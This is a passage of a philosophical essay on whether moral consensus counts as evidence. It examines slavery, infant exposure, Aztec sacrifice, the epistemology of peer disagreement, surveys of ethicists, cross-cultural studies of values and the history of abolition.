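The American judge and historian John Noonan argued that Catholic moral teaching has changed, with slavery, usury and religious liberty among his main examples. In *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), he tells how Newman refused in 1863 to agree with a friend that slavery was intrinsically evil. Newman thought that if it were, Paul would have told Philemon to free his slaves at once. In 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican's department for doctrine, still held that slavery in itself was not contrary to natural or divine law. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council listed slavery among practices that disgrace civilization, and in 1993 Pope John Paul II cited that list to illustrate acts that are evil in themselves.

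Noonan thought the church had given up lesser principles, such as the rule that victors in war may enslave their captives, in favour of greater ones it had always taught, such as Paul's statement that in Christ there is neither slave nor free. This account resembles Webb's and has the same weakness. Catholics had known Paul's statement for eighteen centuries without concluding that slavery was wrong, so something else must explain why they concluded it when they did. Even so, Noonan was more candid than those who claim the church never changed its mind, since the Holy Office and John Paul II cannot both be right about whether slavery is evil in itself.

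### When a later consensus contradicts an earlier one

If a community agrees at one time that slavery is permissible in itself, and at another that it is always wrong, at least one of the agreements is mistaken. That would show that the community's consensus is fallible, even if we didn't know which one was mistaken. Unlike Barnes's argument, this one doesn't assume that slavery is wrong, a premise that a determined defender of slavery could reject.

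A tradition that wants to keep its consensus infallible therefore has to deny either that the two agreements conflict or that one of them was a real consensus. Distinguishing what is permitted from what is required removes the conflict for the open letter, but not for a Catholic who holds that slavery is intrinsically evil. Such a Catholic can say that the earlier agreement did not count, because the church never formally defined it or because nobody asked the slaves. These may be good reasons, but hardly any scholar or bishop gave them at the time. If a consensus can last for over a thousand years and later turn out not to have been one, believers cannot be sure that today's consensus is real, even if a real consensus would be infallible.

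Al-Jisr took a third course and rejected the later agreement, as ISIS did far more brutally. This keeps the old consensus infallible, but anyone who is more certain that slavery is wrong than that a consensus cannot err will see this as a reason to stop treating consensus as infallible.

The remaining option is to admit that the earlier consensus was a mistake. A community that does so can still treat its agreement as evidence, and can compare the earlier consensus with the present one as an outsider would, by asking who took part, who stood to gain and how free people were to object. The modern condemnation of slavery does better in some of these respects, since the descendants of slaves now have a say in it, but it also has weaknesses. In a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Bashir described abolitionist readings of all religious traditions as relatively recent, and Brown stresses that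 Muslims took up the question when European empires were already conquering their lands. If Christians and Muslims changed their minds under the same outside pressures, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

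## Communities that endorse abhorrent practices, and whether they may be discounted

Many Greeks and Romans thought that parents could leave a newborn outdoors to die, and the Aztecs thought it right to kill people for the gods. If agreement can confirm a moral claim, theirs seems to be some evidence that these practices were permissible. Some of the possible reasons for their approval would make it irrelevant, so we may not need the natural reply that people who approved of such practices are not worth consulting about right and wrong.

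### The exposure of infants

Exposing a child meant abandoning it soon after birth, for example on a hillside or a rubbish heap. Many exposed children died, and passers-by took in others, often to raise them as slaves. Historians disagree about how common each outcome was. In a letter from Alexandria in 1 BC, Hilarion tells his pregnant wife to keep the baby if it is a boy and throw it out if it is a girl. He gives no reason and seems to think none is needed.

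Some philosophers approved too. Aristotle, in the *Politics*, wanted a law against rearing deformed children. The Stoic Seneca, in *On Anger*, mentions the drowning of weak and deformed babies as an example of killing from reason instead of anger. Both men thought seriously about ethics, so thoughtlessness can't explain the whole consensus.

But the consensus was never complete. Another Stoic, Musonius Rufus, attacked exposure in the first century AD and criticized rich parents who got rid of later children so the older ones would inherit more. The historian Tacitus listed the Jews' refusal to kill unwanted children among their peculiar customs. Philo of Alexandria called exposure murder, and Christian writers such as Justin Martyr condemned it. In 374, under Christian emperors, Roman law made killing an infant a capital crime. The father usually decided whether to keep a child, and hardly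 anyone recorded what mothers thought.

### Aztec human sacrifice

Most of the written evidence about Aztec sacrifice dates from after the Spanish conquest of 1521. The fullest account is by Bernardino de Sahagún, a Franciscan friar who interviewed Aztec elders. Spaniards had a motive to exaggerate, since human sacrifice helped justify the conquest, but they did not invent it. Since 2015 archaeologists in Mexico City have uncovered part of a rack that held hundreds of human skulls. The skulls are good evidence of the killing, but not of what people thought about it.

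In the Aztecs' story of creation, the sun would not move across the sky until the gods sacrificed themselves. People therefore owed the gods a debt, which they paid in blood to keep the sun moving and the rain falling. Priests and rulers taught this doctrine and held human sacrifices at public festivals. The victims included war captives, slaves and children. Neighbouring peoples, including the Tlaxcalans, also practised human sacrifice. The Tlaxcalans were therefore not protesting against the practice when they helped the Spaniards destroy the Aztec capital.

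The best-known native objector to human sacrifice is Nezahualcoyotl, a fifteenth-century king of Texcoco. But the story of his objections comes from Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a Christian descendant who wrote more than a century after the king's death and wanted to make him look good. Many historians doubt the story. If captives or slaves objected, probably no one wrote it down.

The Spanish friar Bartolomé de las Casas used the consensus on human sacrifice to defend the Aztecs. In *In Defense of the Indians*, which he wrote for a debate at Valladolid in 1550, he argued that a view is probable if the wisest people one knows accept it. Every nation the Aztecs knew practised human sacrifice, and their own learned men approved of it. Las Casas therefore thought their mistake was excusable and that Spain could not justly make war on them for it. This seems right as a defence of the Aztecs'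 rationality, but it also means that someone can follow the best available consensus and do something terrible.

### Hume on the Athenians

Hume, in *A Dialogue*, tries to show that people who reach shocking verdicts can share our moral principles. A traveller, Palamedes, describes a country named Fourli, whose most admired citizen married his sister, killed his own child, joined friends in stabbing a man who had once saved his life, and finally hanged himself to general applause. The narrator protests that such manners are hardly compatible with human nature. Palamedes then reveals that he has been describing the ancients, mainly the Athenians, under invented names, and that the stabbing is the murder of Caesar.

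The narrator answers by describing the French of his own day as they would have looked to an Athenian. They kill their friends in duels over a joke, and they imprison some of their children for life, in convents, so that another can inherit everything. Mazza, in *Exposing the Children*, reports that Hume considered exposure almost as innocent as this French custom. He even thought exposure might have increased the ancient population, because people who knew they could get rid of a child were less afraid to marry, and once the child was born, natural affection usually stopped them from doing it. If Hume was right, the Greeks' approval of exposure was partly approval of something that most of them could not bring themselves to do.

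Palamedes concludes that custom and fashion are the chief basis of morality. The narrator replies that the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south, yet both rise in the same mountains and are driven by the same gravity. An Athenian father, asked why he killed his child, would say he did it out of love, because the poverty the child would inherit was worse than a death it could not fear or feel. Hume thinks people everywhere approve of qualities because they are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. Their moral judgments differ because they disagree about what is useful, live in different circumstances, or have customs that favour one of these sources of approval over another.

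Hume's account of the poor father is good, but it gives him the best available excuse. Poverty does not explain the conduct of the rich parents whom Musonius attacked, and it only partly explains Hilarion's preference for a boy, since daughters needed dowries but sons also had to be fed.

Hume also admits an exception that matters for belief communities. Palamedes asks about "artificial lives", which are lived by the rules of a philosophy or a religion. People admired both the Greek philosopher Diogenes, who indulged his appetites in public, and the French Catholic writer Pascal, who denied himself even innocent pleasures. The narrator answers that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that when people leave common life for superstition or philosophical enthusiasm, nobody can predict what they will approve of. Hume's claim that moral principles are uniform therefore applies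 better to ordinary Athenians than to Aztec priests, who believed that the sun needed human sacrifice.

### Which explanations remove the weight of the dissent

Explanations of why a community endorsed something abhorrent fall into four kinds, and they have different effects on its value as evidence.

The Aztecs' approval of human sacrifice depended on the false belief that the sun would stop without blood, so it gives us no reason to think that the practice was right. At most, their agreement supports the claim that it is right to kill a few people when everyone would otherwise die, which philosophers still dispute.

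A father who cannot feed his child and leaves it outdoors to die may agree with us that people who can feed their children must keep them. If he does, his verdict does not conflict with ours, because it applies to different circumstances.

**Self-interest.** People may approve of a practice because they benefit from it. Aztec warriors rose in rank by taking captives, and the public killings frightened subject towns. Rich Roman families kept their estates together. Like the landowners' agreement about harvest work, approval from people with such motives is very weak evidence that the practice is right. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams describes a related failing, "affected ignorance", which is choosing not to know what one can and should know.

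Some communities may have shared our factual beliefs, faced similar circumstances and had nothing to gain, but cared less about newborn babies than we do. We could not discount their dissent, because only a difference in basic values would explain it.

The categories overlap. A belief about the sun may have survived partly because it made the rulers more powerful. We also can't easily tell which explanation is correct, because we rarely see one factor change while the others stay the same. The sun kept rising after the Aztecs stopped making sacrifices, but the Spaniards had forced them to stop, so we can't tell whether losing the belief would have been enough to end the sacrifices.

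### The search for a difference in basic values

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a disagreement of the fourth kind among the Hopi of Arizona and reported his results in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults he asked saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic attitudes to animal suffering.

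Moody-Adams criticized this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To show that two peoples disagree about the same act, an observer has to know that they see it in the same way, which requires knowing a great deal about their other beliefs. Asking a few questions about pain and the afterlife cannot rule out every relevant belief about birds. She also argued that observers are too quick to assume that a culture is unanimous, when its members may disagree. In addition, many white Americans of the 1950s hunted for sport, so they and the Hopi may have agreed that an animal's pain matters somewhat but differed over which amusements justify it.

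More recent work on honour uses better measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett on why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They traced the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many early settlers in the South came from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a violent reputation discouraged cattle thieves. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argued that this moral difference might well survive even if everyone were informed and unbiased. Critics answer that people on either side might change their minds if they thought about their moral beliefs more systematically.

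Even if southerners have different basic values, the research suggests that those values came from the economics of cattle. That is a debunking explanation, so their approval of violence carries less weight. Before concluding that northern attitudes were more reliable, we would have to examine their origins just as closely.

### Dismissing a community for its verdict

Suppose some dissent remains that we cannot explain away. It would be circular to discount the Romans' approval of exposing infants on the grounds that the practice is wrong and the Romans were therefore bad judges. A Charleston slaveholder could have used the same test to discount the abolitionists, and Tacitus could have used it to discount the Jews.

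Conciliationists are philosophers who think that disagreement should often lower our confidence. *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (Vavova 2014) gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each owes $43 and the other gets $49, and in the past they have been right equally often. Each should become less sure of the answer. Neither may dismiss the other's answer by saying, for example, "We're equally good at this, but the answer is $43, so you must have slipped up this time." Conciliationists rule out that reply with a principle called Independence: when I assess how reliable you are on a disputed question, I must set aside my own answer and the reasoning that led me to it.

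The philosopher Adam Elga argues that when you disagree with someone you consider as good a judge as you are, you should be only 50% confident that you are right. Suppose you and a friend like this judge a long series of horse races. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after many disagreements you could, absurdly, be almost certain that you were the better judge without ever checking who won.

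McGrath argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008) that a belief does not amount to knowledge if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to suspect that person of error than yourself. According to McGrath, many of our views on abortion, the death penalty and similar subjects are of this kind. The principle is close to Sidgwick's fourth condition, though Sidgwick was concerned with certainty rather than knowledge.

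The main rival to conciliationism holds that the right response to disagreement depends on who has judged the evidence correctly. Kelly argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once I have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement alone need not make it irrational to keep my view, and keeping it may even be the only reasonable response. On this account, Aristotle's opinion of deformed children need not trouble someone who has weighed the reasons properly. Kelly's later work on common consent, discussed above, gives other people's opinions more weight. The later position seems better, because people who have misjudged the evidence usually also feel that they have examined it thoroughly.

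Independence allows us to criticize a community on grounds that do not assume the disputed practice was wrong. We can still point out that Roman fathers did not consult mothers, that rich families profited, and that the Aztecs were wrong about the sun. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* argues that supporters of gender equality and of same-sex marriage are now in a position to think themselves less likely to be mistaken than their opponents. McGrath has admitted that people may have had such an advantage on some questions in the past.

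### Judging a community by its other beliefs

Elga thinks we may also judge a community's reliability by its views on related moral questions. In his example, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how important rights are. Even setting aside her view of abortion, the first friend thinks the second is wrong about most of these related questions. She therefore does not expect him to be as reliable as she is about abortion, so he is not her peer on that subject, however clever and well informed he is.

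By this argument, Romans who enjoyed watching gladiators kill each other had already shown poor judgement about the value of life. One objection is that if we and the Romans disagree about a whole cluster of questions, we should treat the entire cluster as disputed and set aside all of our views on it. Elga replies that once we set aside so much, there is no longer any fact about how reliable we think the other side is. He compares this to being asked for your opinion of Jennifer Lopez, which you could give while setting aside what the tabloids say, but not while setting aside the assumption that the Earth exists.

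Vavova makes the same point with three people who disagree with you about abortion. Ann agrees with you about every other moral question, Beth disagrees about many of them, and Clarisse, a homicidal sociopath, disagrees about all of them. Ann's dissent should worry you most, because you share enough with her to have good reason to think she is reliable. You have no such reason to trust Clarisse. Vavova thinks we must revise our beliefs only when we have good independent reason to consider the other person at least as reliable as ourselves. A stricter rule would make us revise unless we had independent reason to consider ourselves more reliable. Under that rule, someone who disagreed with us about everything could force us to give up all our beliefs, because we would have no common ground on which to defend any of them.

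The dissent hardest to dismiss therefore comes from people who share one's doctrine. When the Baptists divided in 1845, northern and southern members agreed about nearly everything except slavery. Neither side could say, on moral or religious grounds unrelated to slavery, that the other had poor judgement. Musonius's dissent should have troubled Seneca's admirers for the same reason, since he and Seneca were both Stoics.

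One problem with this test is that Thornwell could use it to disregard abolitionists because they were socialists or unbelievers, and he more or less did. Under the test, the more a group's morality differs from the critic's, the less the critic can learn from it. Real communities that approved of terrible things were also not much like Clarisse. As Hume points out, an Athenian would have admired courage, fidelity, humanity and good sense, much as a Frenchman did. We share too much with the Athenians to discount their verdict simply because they were different, so we have to point to particular faults in how they reached it.

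### How often moral philosophers agree

McGrath's conclusion threatens moral philosophers in particular, since they know the same arguments and have similar training. To find out how much they disagree, Mark Boespflug (2025) surveyed 364 people with advanced degrees in philosophy, most of whom worked in ethics, and published charts of the answers on a website, *ethics data*. Among those who took a side, 91% thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy and 82.5% in the next three, but only 51% in the last three. Among those who specialized in punishment or claimed competence in it, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal. Respondents were divided almost evenly about which general moral theory is correct.

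In a second survey, 48 of the 136 ethicists invited from randomly chosen American universities and colleges responded. All 48 thought that chattel slavery and killing people for their religious beliefs were immoral. More than 97% said the same of footbinding, female circumcision and torture as a punishment. Only a minority of the study's hundred or so questions divided the philosophers evenly. Boespflug infers that disagreement among ethicists is too limited to support general moral scepticism.

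It is less clear that these majorities are good evidence for their views, because there were about ten liberal participants for every conservative. Boespflug argues that the participants' judgements are fairly independent, since philosophers with quite different theories reach the same practical conclusions, and this does count in the majorities' favour. He also says that being conservative did not predict participants' views on most issues, but it clearly did on abortion. In the first survey, only 11% of conservatives thought that first-trimester abortion should be legal. In the second, nearly all the percentages for conservatives are multiples of 25, so there may have been only about four of them. The imbalance matters less on slavery, where we would expect liberal and conservative philosophers to agree anyway.

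### Relying on the moral evidence itself

Kieran Setiya thinks conciliationists concede too much. He imagines meeting a stranger who agrees with you about everything outside ethics but thinks, for example, that people should be utterly selfish. If the stranger counts as your peer, then under conciliationism you should become agnostic. Setiya answers that we should condemn moral monsters rather than defer to them. In *Does Moral Theory Corrupt Youth?* (2010), he argues for standards of justification that are "biased toward the truth".

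*Knowing Right from Wrong* (Kurth 2013), a review of Setiya's book of the same title, explains Setiya's view of moral evidence. On this view, the non-moral facts that make an act wrong are also the evidence that it is wrong. For example, a newborn left on a hillside will suffer from cold and die. These facts support the conclusion that exposing the newborn is wrong, and they do not support the opposite conclusion, however coherent a system someone builds around it. A person who correctly condemns exposure therefore has better evidence than someone who approves of it, and she does not have to claim any special reliability for herself.

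One objection is that the abhorrent community can say the same of us. Seneca could have said that a baby's deformity is evidence in favor of drowning the child, and that anyone who disagrees is responding badly to the facts. Setiya can accept that both sides would say this and still hold that only one would be right. Similarly, two witnesses may both swear they saw an accident when only one was there. This is a fair reply to the claim that the two sides are equally justified.

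But Setiya's standard does not help people find out whether their own community is the mistaken one. Furman would have applied it with complete confidence. Kurth also finds Setiya's account incomplete, because it doesn't explain how people recognize which non-moral facts make an act wrong, beyond the hope that human nature disposes us to get this right. Setiya may be correct about what justifies us in condemning exposure, but people who suspect that their own community has gone wrong also need other evidence, such as whether it profited from the practice or silenced its critics.

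### A world that approves of torture

If we treat agreement among communities as evidence for a moral claim, it seems that enough agreement could persuade us that it is permissible to torture people for amusement.

Suppose we start with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the claim that torture for amusement is permissible. Ten independent endorsements of the kind described earlier have a combined likelihood ratio of 57.7, which leaves the odds at about 173 to 1 against. But twenty-three would bring the odds to about even, and thirty would make us 95% confident that the claim is true.

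This result depends on its assumptions, and very small doubts about them are enough to change it, so it does not prove that agreement is not evidence in ethics. If there is just one chance in a million that all twenty-three communities follow a common source, their combined ratio drops from about 11,000 to about 21, and the odds remain about 470 to 1 against. It is hard to imagine being sure enough to rule out even that small a chance that twenty-three human societies share a teacher, an interest or an inherited taste for cruelty.

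The calculation also assumes that we know how reliable the communities are. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they are right about questions of cruelty only 40% of the time, not 60%. The ratio for twenty-three endorsements is then about 98, and further endorsements could not raise it above 99, so the odds would never fall below about 100 to 1 against. Our confidence that these communities are bad judges of cruelty would rise from 1% to about 98%.

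So we may conclude that these communities are bad judges partly because their verdict is abhorrent, which Independence seemed to forbid. Elga's version of conciliationism leaves some room for this. He borrows an example from David Christensen in which two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have said that if either's answer seemed insane to the other, it was probably a mistake. She can therefore trust her own answer without assuming that it is right. Moral revulsion could play a similar role if it had a good record, but its record is mixed, since many people once felt it at marriages between black and white people. And if each side finds the other's answer insane, the reaction favours neither.

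A slaveholder who began with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of slavery could use the same mathematics to conclude that abolitionists were bad judges of morality. He could use the method to work out how much to change his mind, but to discover that his starting odds were wrong, he would have to consider the reasons against slavery and ask where his confidence came from.

The result is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that the communities are independent and that we know how reliable they are. If both assumptions held, and those who were tortured had also freely agreed, we would have to take the endorsements seriously. Someone who thinks that no amount of agreement could matter has to give the claim a probability of exactly zero, since enough independent evidence will overcome any other starting probability.

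### A perfectly consistent Caligula

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street have discussed an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible. He has all the facts right, never contradicts himself and has thought his values through. Since neither mistakes nor unusual circumstances explain his view, he seems to differ from us only in his basic values.

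Vavova points out that nobody actually disagrees with us as this Caligula does. We can imagine a consistent opponent of any moral claim, true or false, so the mere possibility of one is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). If we did meet Caligula, we would share no moral beliefs with him by which to judge him reliable. He would therefore not be our peer, and conciliationism would not require us to become less certain that cruelty is wrong.

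It would not show that we were entitled to our certainty either. Vavova concedes that carrying on as before can look like "epistemic narcissism", and leaves the question of whether we may do so to a more general theory of rationality. The Athenian father is easier to answer because he claims to act out of love for his child. We could tell him that the child might prefer a poor life to none, and he would have some reason to listen.

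## Values shared by nearly all societies and the worldwide rejection of slavery

Societies that share no doctrine seem to agree on some moral claims, and such agreement should be better evidence than the consensus of a single church. There are two strong candidates. Almost every society anthropologists have studied praises certain conduct, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Over about two hundred years, every country has stopped recognising slavery in its laws.

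### Seven values in sixty societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If two herders want the same pasture, for example, they can avoid a fight by dividing it or by leaving it to whoever was there first. According to the theory, fairness originated in the first solution and respect for property in the second. The other five values are helping one's family, helping one's group, reciprocity (which includes revenge as well as returning favours), bravery and deference to superiors. If the theory is correct, people everywhere should regard all seven as good.

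The researchers used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' accounts of different peoples. They took a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions, each society described in at least 1,200 pages, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of them read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as morally good or bad. A third person who did not know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

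Of the 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs indicate that the people of Chuuk normally approved of respecting property.

The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it looks. The coders could count even a mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made favourable judgements easy to find. They also found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values in each society, and found fairness in just 15% of societies. Most of the missing values are probably gaps in the record, since the researchers tended to find more values where they had more paragraphs to read. Still, finding no society that condemns any of the seven is a weaker result than finding that every society approves of them all.

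Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words and phrases associated with each value, such as "gallant" for bravery and "split the difference" for fairness, and had a computer count them in 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. The table compares the share of societies in which each method found each value. The word lists for bravery also covered generosity.

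| Value | Human readers, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |

The word count overstates how common most of the values are. It marked 579 paragraphs from the original societies as about family values, but human readers had found those values in only 110 of them. It would also give a passage the same score whether the passage called helping one's family right or wrong. Alfano and colleagues think this is probably not a major problem, because nearly all the hand-coded judgements were favourable. But that means the evidence of approval still comes mainly from the first 60 societies.

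Curry and colleagues conclude that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong" about whether any moral rules are universal. This is unfair to Locke, who made an exception for the rules a society needs to hold together. Rules that solve problems of cooperation fall under that exception.

The agreement is also fairly shallow. The philosopher David Wong, commenting on the study, points out that societies have to decide what to do when these values conflict. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. The psychologists Robert Kurzban and Kristopher Smith, who also commented, cite an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and the two had to share the earnings. Both players could say they favoured fairness, but the harder worker thought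 it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

### How the same values could support slavery

A man could act on all seven values while enslaving people. Suppose he joins a raid on a distant village, where he fights bravely and obeys his chief. He divides the captives fairly with his companions and gives one to a friend in return for a favour. His neighbours respect his ownership of the rest, whose labour helps to feed his family and his village.

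The evidence from the 60 societies is compatible with this. In their instructions to coders, Curry and colleagues described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". They also mention that societies differed over who could own what, and they list "each other" among the possible possessions. Alfano and colleagues found several peoples who admired theft from outsiders. The Bedouin, for example, considered stealing an enemy's cattle "an exploit to be proud of".

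The dispute about slavery was largely about who belongs to the group, which a rule to help one's group does not specify. The agreement on the seven values therefore supports the claim that people owe loyalty, fairness and respect for property to someone, but not that they owe them to everyone.

The theory does allow one criticism of the raider. Curry and colleagues hold that people condemn cooperation that comes at the expense of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. One could argue that the raiders and the villagers would have done better to trade. But the researchers did not test whether societies condemned slave raiding on these grounds, and many plainly did not.

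### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper in London about customs that seemed to occur together in many societies. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of the societies were independent cases, since some might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from the same ancestors. Anthropologists now call this Galton's problem. It resembles the problem of ten communities that follow one source, except that the members of these societies may not know that a source exists.

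The island nations of Tonga and Tuvalu are more than 1,500 kilometres apart, but they have similar languages and customs because both inherited them from a Polynesian population over a thousand years ago. Someone who counts them as two separate societies may be counting one tradition twice. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), who give this example in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, found that geographical closeness and shared ancestry often accounted for more than half of the differences between nations in wealth and values. Of 50 highly cited studies that compared national values, only 8% tried to allow for this.

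Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, though they admit that some of it remains. They found the values about equally often in all six regions, which makes it less likely that the values spread recently from one part of the world. The later study covers four times as many societies, but its sample is more likely to include neighbouring or closely related societies, so it provides less than four times as much independent evidence.

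Even peoples who have had no contact for tens of thousands of years share human biology. Natural selection favours parents who look after their children, whether or not they have a duty to do so. We would therefore expect people everywhere to approve of parental care even if there were no moral truth to discover. Solving Galton's problem would rule out copying and recent common ancestors as explanations for the agreement, but not shared biology.

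### Whether so much agreement counts against moral realism

Sauer (2019), in *The Argument from Agreement*, argues that widespread moral agreement counts against moral realism. Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, explains Sauer's reasoning. Finding out the truth about an objective subject often takes painstaking work by professionals, so we should expect people who haven't done that work to disagree. Before modern astronomy, for example, people had very different ideas about what the stars were. If moral facts were similarly independent of us, people should disagree about them a great deal. Sauer thinks they disagree rather little, and concludes that there are no such facts.

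The argument assumes that moral facts would be hard to discover. A blog post that shares Sauer's title, *the argument from agreement* (2020), objects that realism does not imply this. Realism is the view that moral facts do not depend on our agreement, so by itself it implies neither agreement nor disagreement. Everyone agrees on the objective fact that fire burns, and perhaps it is just as easy to see that neglecting one's children is wrong. Sauer could answer that we know how people find out about fire, while nobody has explained how they would perceive wrongness. This challenge to realism is serious, but it would be just as serious if people disagreed about morality.

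Singh adds that Sauer's reasoning would turn disagreement into evidence for realism. Moral philosophers have worked painstakingly for centuries and still disagree about which general theory is correct, as Sauer would expect in an objective field. Other philosophers cite the same disagreement as evidence against realism. Singh concludes that the disagreement has no value as evidence either way. Its value seems instead to depend on how hard moral facts would be to find. If they would be easy to find, agreement supports realism, but if they would be hard, quick and effortless agreement counts against it.

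People came to agree on rejecting slavery late, after long arguments and against strong resistance, so Sauer's argument does not apply to this agreement. If anything, the agreement looks like the gradual discovery of a difficult truth.

### How slavery became illegal

In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world. Vermont's constitution of 1777 prohibited adult slavery. In 1791 enslaved people rebelled in the French colony that became Haiti, and in 1794 France abolished slavery in its colonies, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and began to free the slaves in most of its colonies in 1834. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. Governments that joined the Slavery Convention of 1926 agreed to work towards complete abolition. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962, and in 1981 Mauritania became the last country to do so.

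Such laws do not always change what people do. Mauritania did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007. The legal scholars Katarina Schwarz and Jean Allain reported in 2020 that almost half of all countries still had no criminal law against enslaving someone, though none recognised ownership of people. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. But those who profit from forced labour now usually hide it or call it something else, whereas Furman defended slavery in a letter to a governor.

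### Moral truth as the explanation

Some philosophers think the best explanation of this change is that slavery really was wrong and people came to see it. Hassan (2019), in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, examines their arguments, including one from Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith observed that people have often resolved deep moral disagreements partly by arguing about them, and gave workers' rights, women's rights and democracy as examples. He thought they were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. We reason similarly about science. Physicists once disagreed about whether atoms exist, and the best explanation of why they now agree is that atoms exist and experiments showed it.

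Michael Huemer made the broader claim in 2016 that moral opinion has been moving towards liberalism for thousands of years. By liberalism he means recognising people as equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing unjustified violence and coercion. In his view the trend has affected almost every country, has sped up in the last two centuries, and extends to war, torture, women's suffrage and colonial rule. He asks, "Why was slavery abolished?" and answers, "Because slavery was unjust." He believes that reason allows people to grasp moral truths once they overcome their biases, and that those who deny this have to treat the trend as a huge coincidence.

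Slavery had been unjust for thousands of years before anyone abolished it, so its injustice alone cannot explain why abolition came when it did. Huemer also has to show that people became better at recognising injustice.

Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have converged, but he points out that people can come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. In an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room watched a stationary spot of light that seemed to move. They gave different estimates of how far it moved, but their estimates grew more alike when they had to state them in a group. Moral debate may likewise produce agreement if people are afraid to stand out, and it may also reward good speakers instead of good arguments.

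People can also converge on moral views without debate. Hassan mentions Scandinavian nobles who gained wealth and security by becoming Christians, and non-Muslims under Islamic rule who could escape a special tax by converting. Their descendants grew up with the new moral views and held them sincerely. Someone who surveyed those descendants would find a real consensus, although their ancestors had converted for money or safety.

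A realist can reply that such causes might explain why moral views changed in one country, but not why they changed in the same direction in so many. Hassan answers that a single non-rational cause could operate in many places. His example is Friedrich Nietzsche's theory that the weak, out of resentment, promoted equality and compassion to protect themselves from the strong. Since every hierarchical society has weak members who resent the strong, similar values could appear in all of them. Hassan does not claim that this theory is true, but he thinks the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine Smith's argument. That seems too strong, because a rival explanation weakens the evidence only to the extent that it is plausible. Nietzsche's theory is not a very plausible account of why British Quakers, who were often prosperous merchants, campaigned against the slave trade.

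Jeroen Hopster proposes more ordinary causes in *Explaining Historical Moral Convergence* (2019), a reply to Huemer. As technology and trade made societies more alike and brought them into contact, they needed rules that let strangers cooperate. People taught these rules to their children, drew lessons from wars and other disasters, and noticed inconsistencies in their own views. Noticing an inconsistency takes reason but does not require moral facts. A man who thinks that all human beings have rights and that his slaves do not can become consistent by giving up either belief, or by denying that his slaves are human. Together, Hopster's causes could explain a broad trend without a huge coincidence.

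Huemer also argues that anyone who would count persistent disagreement as evidence against realism must count convergence as evidence for it. Hassan rejects this symmetry. Huemer is right that convergence would then count in favor of realism, but the two kinds of evidence need not be equally strong. If trade, imitation and pressure would probably have made people agree even if realism were false, their agreement supports realism only slightly.

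Hassan concludes that realists need to study the history and show that good arguments, and not other causes, did most of the work.

### Economics, empire and treaties

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when its sugar colonies were in decline and no longer served the interests of British capitalists. If he was right, British opinion depended on sugar profits much as southern opinion depended on cotton profits.

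Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and growing when Britain banned it. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign to suppress the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. Economic interest therefore does not seem to explain why Britain took up the cause, so Britain's condemnation of the trade counts for more as evidence, like that of the Quakers who freed their slaves at a loss.

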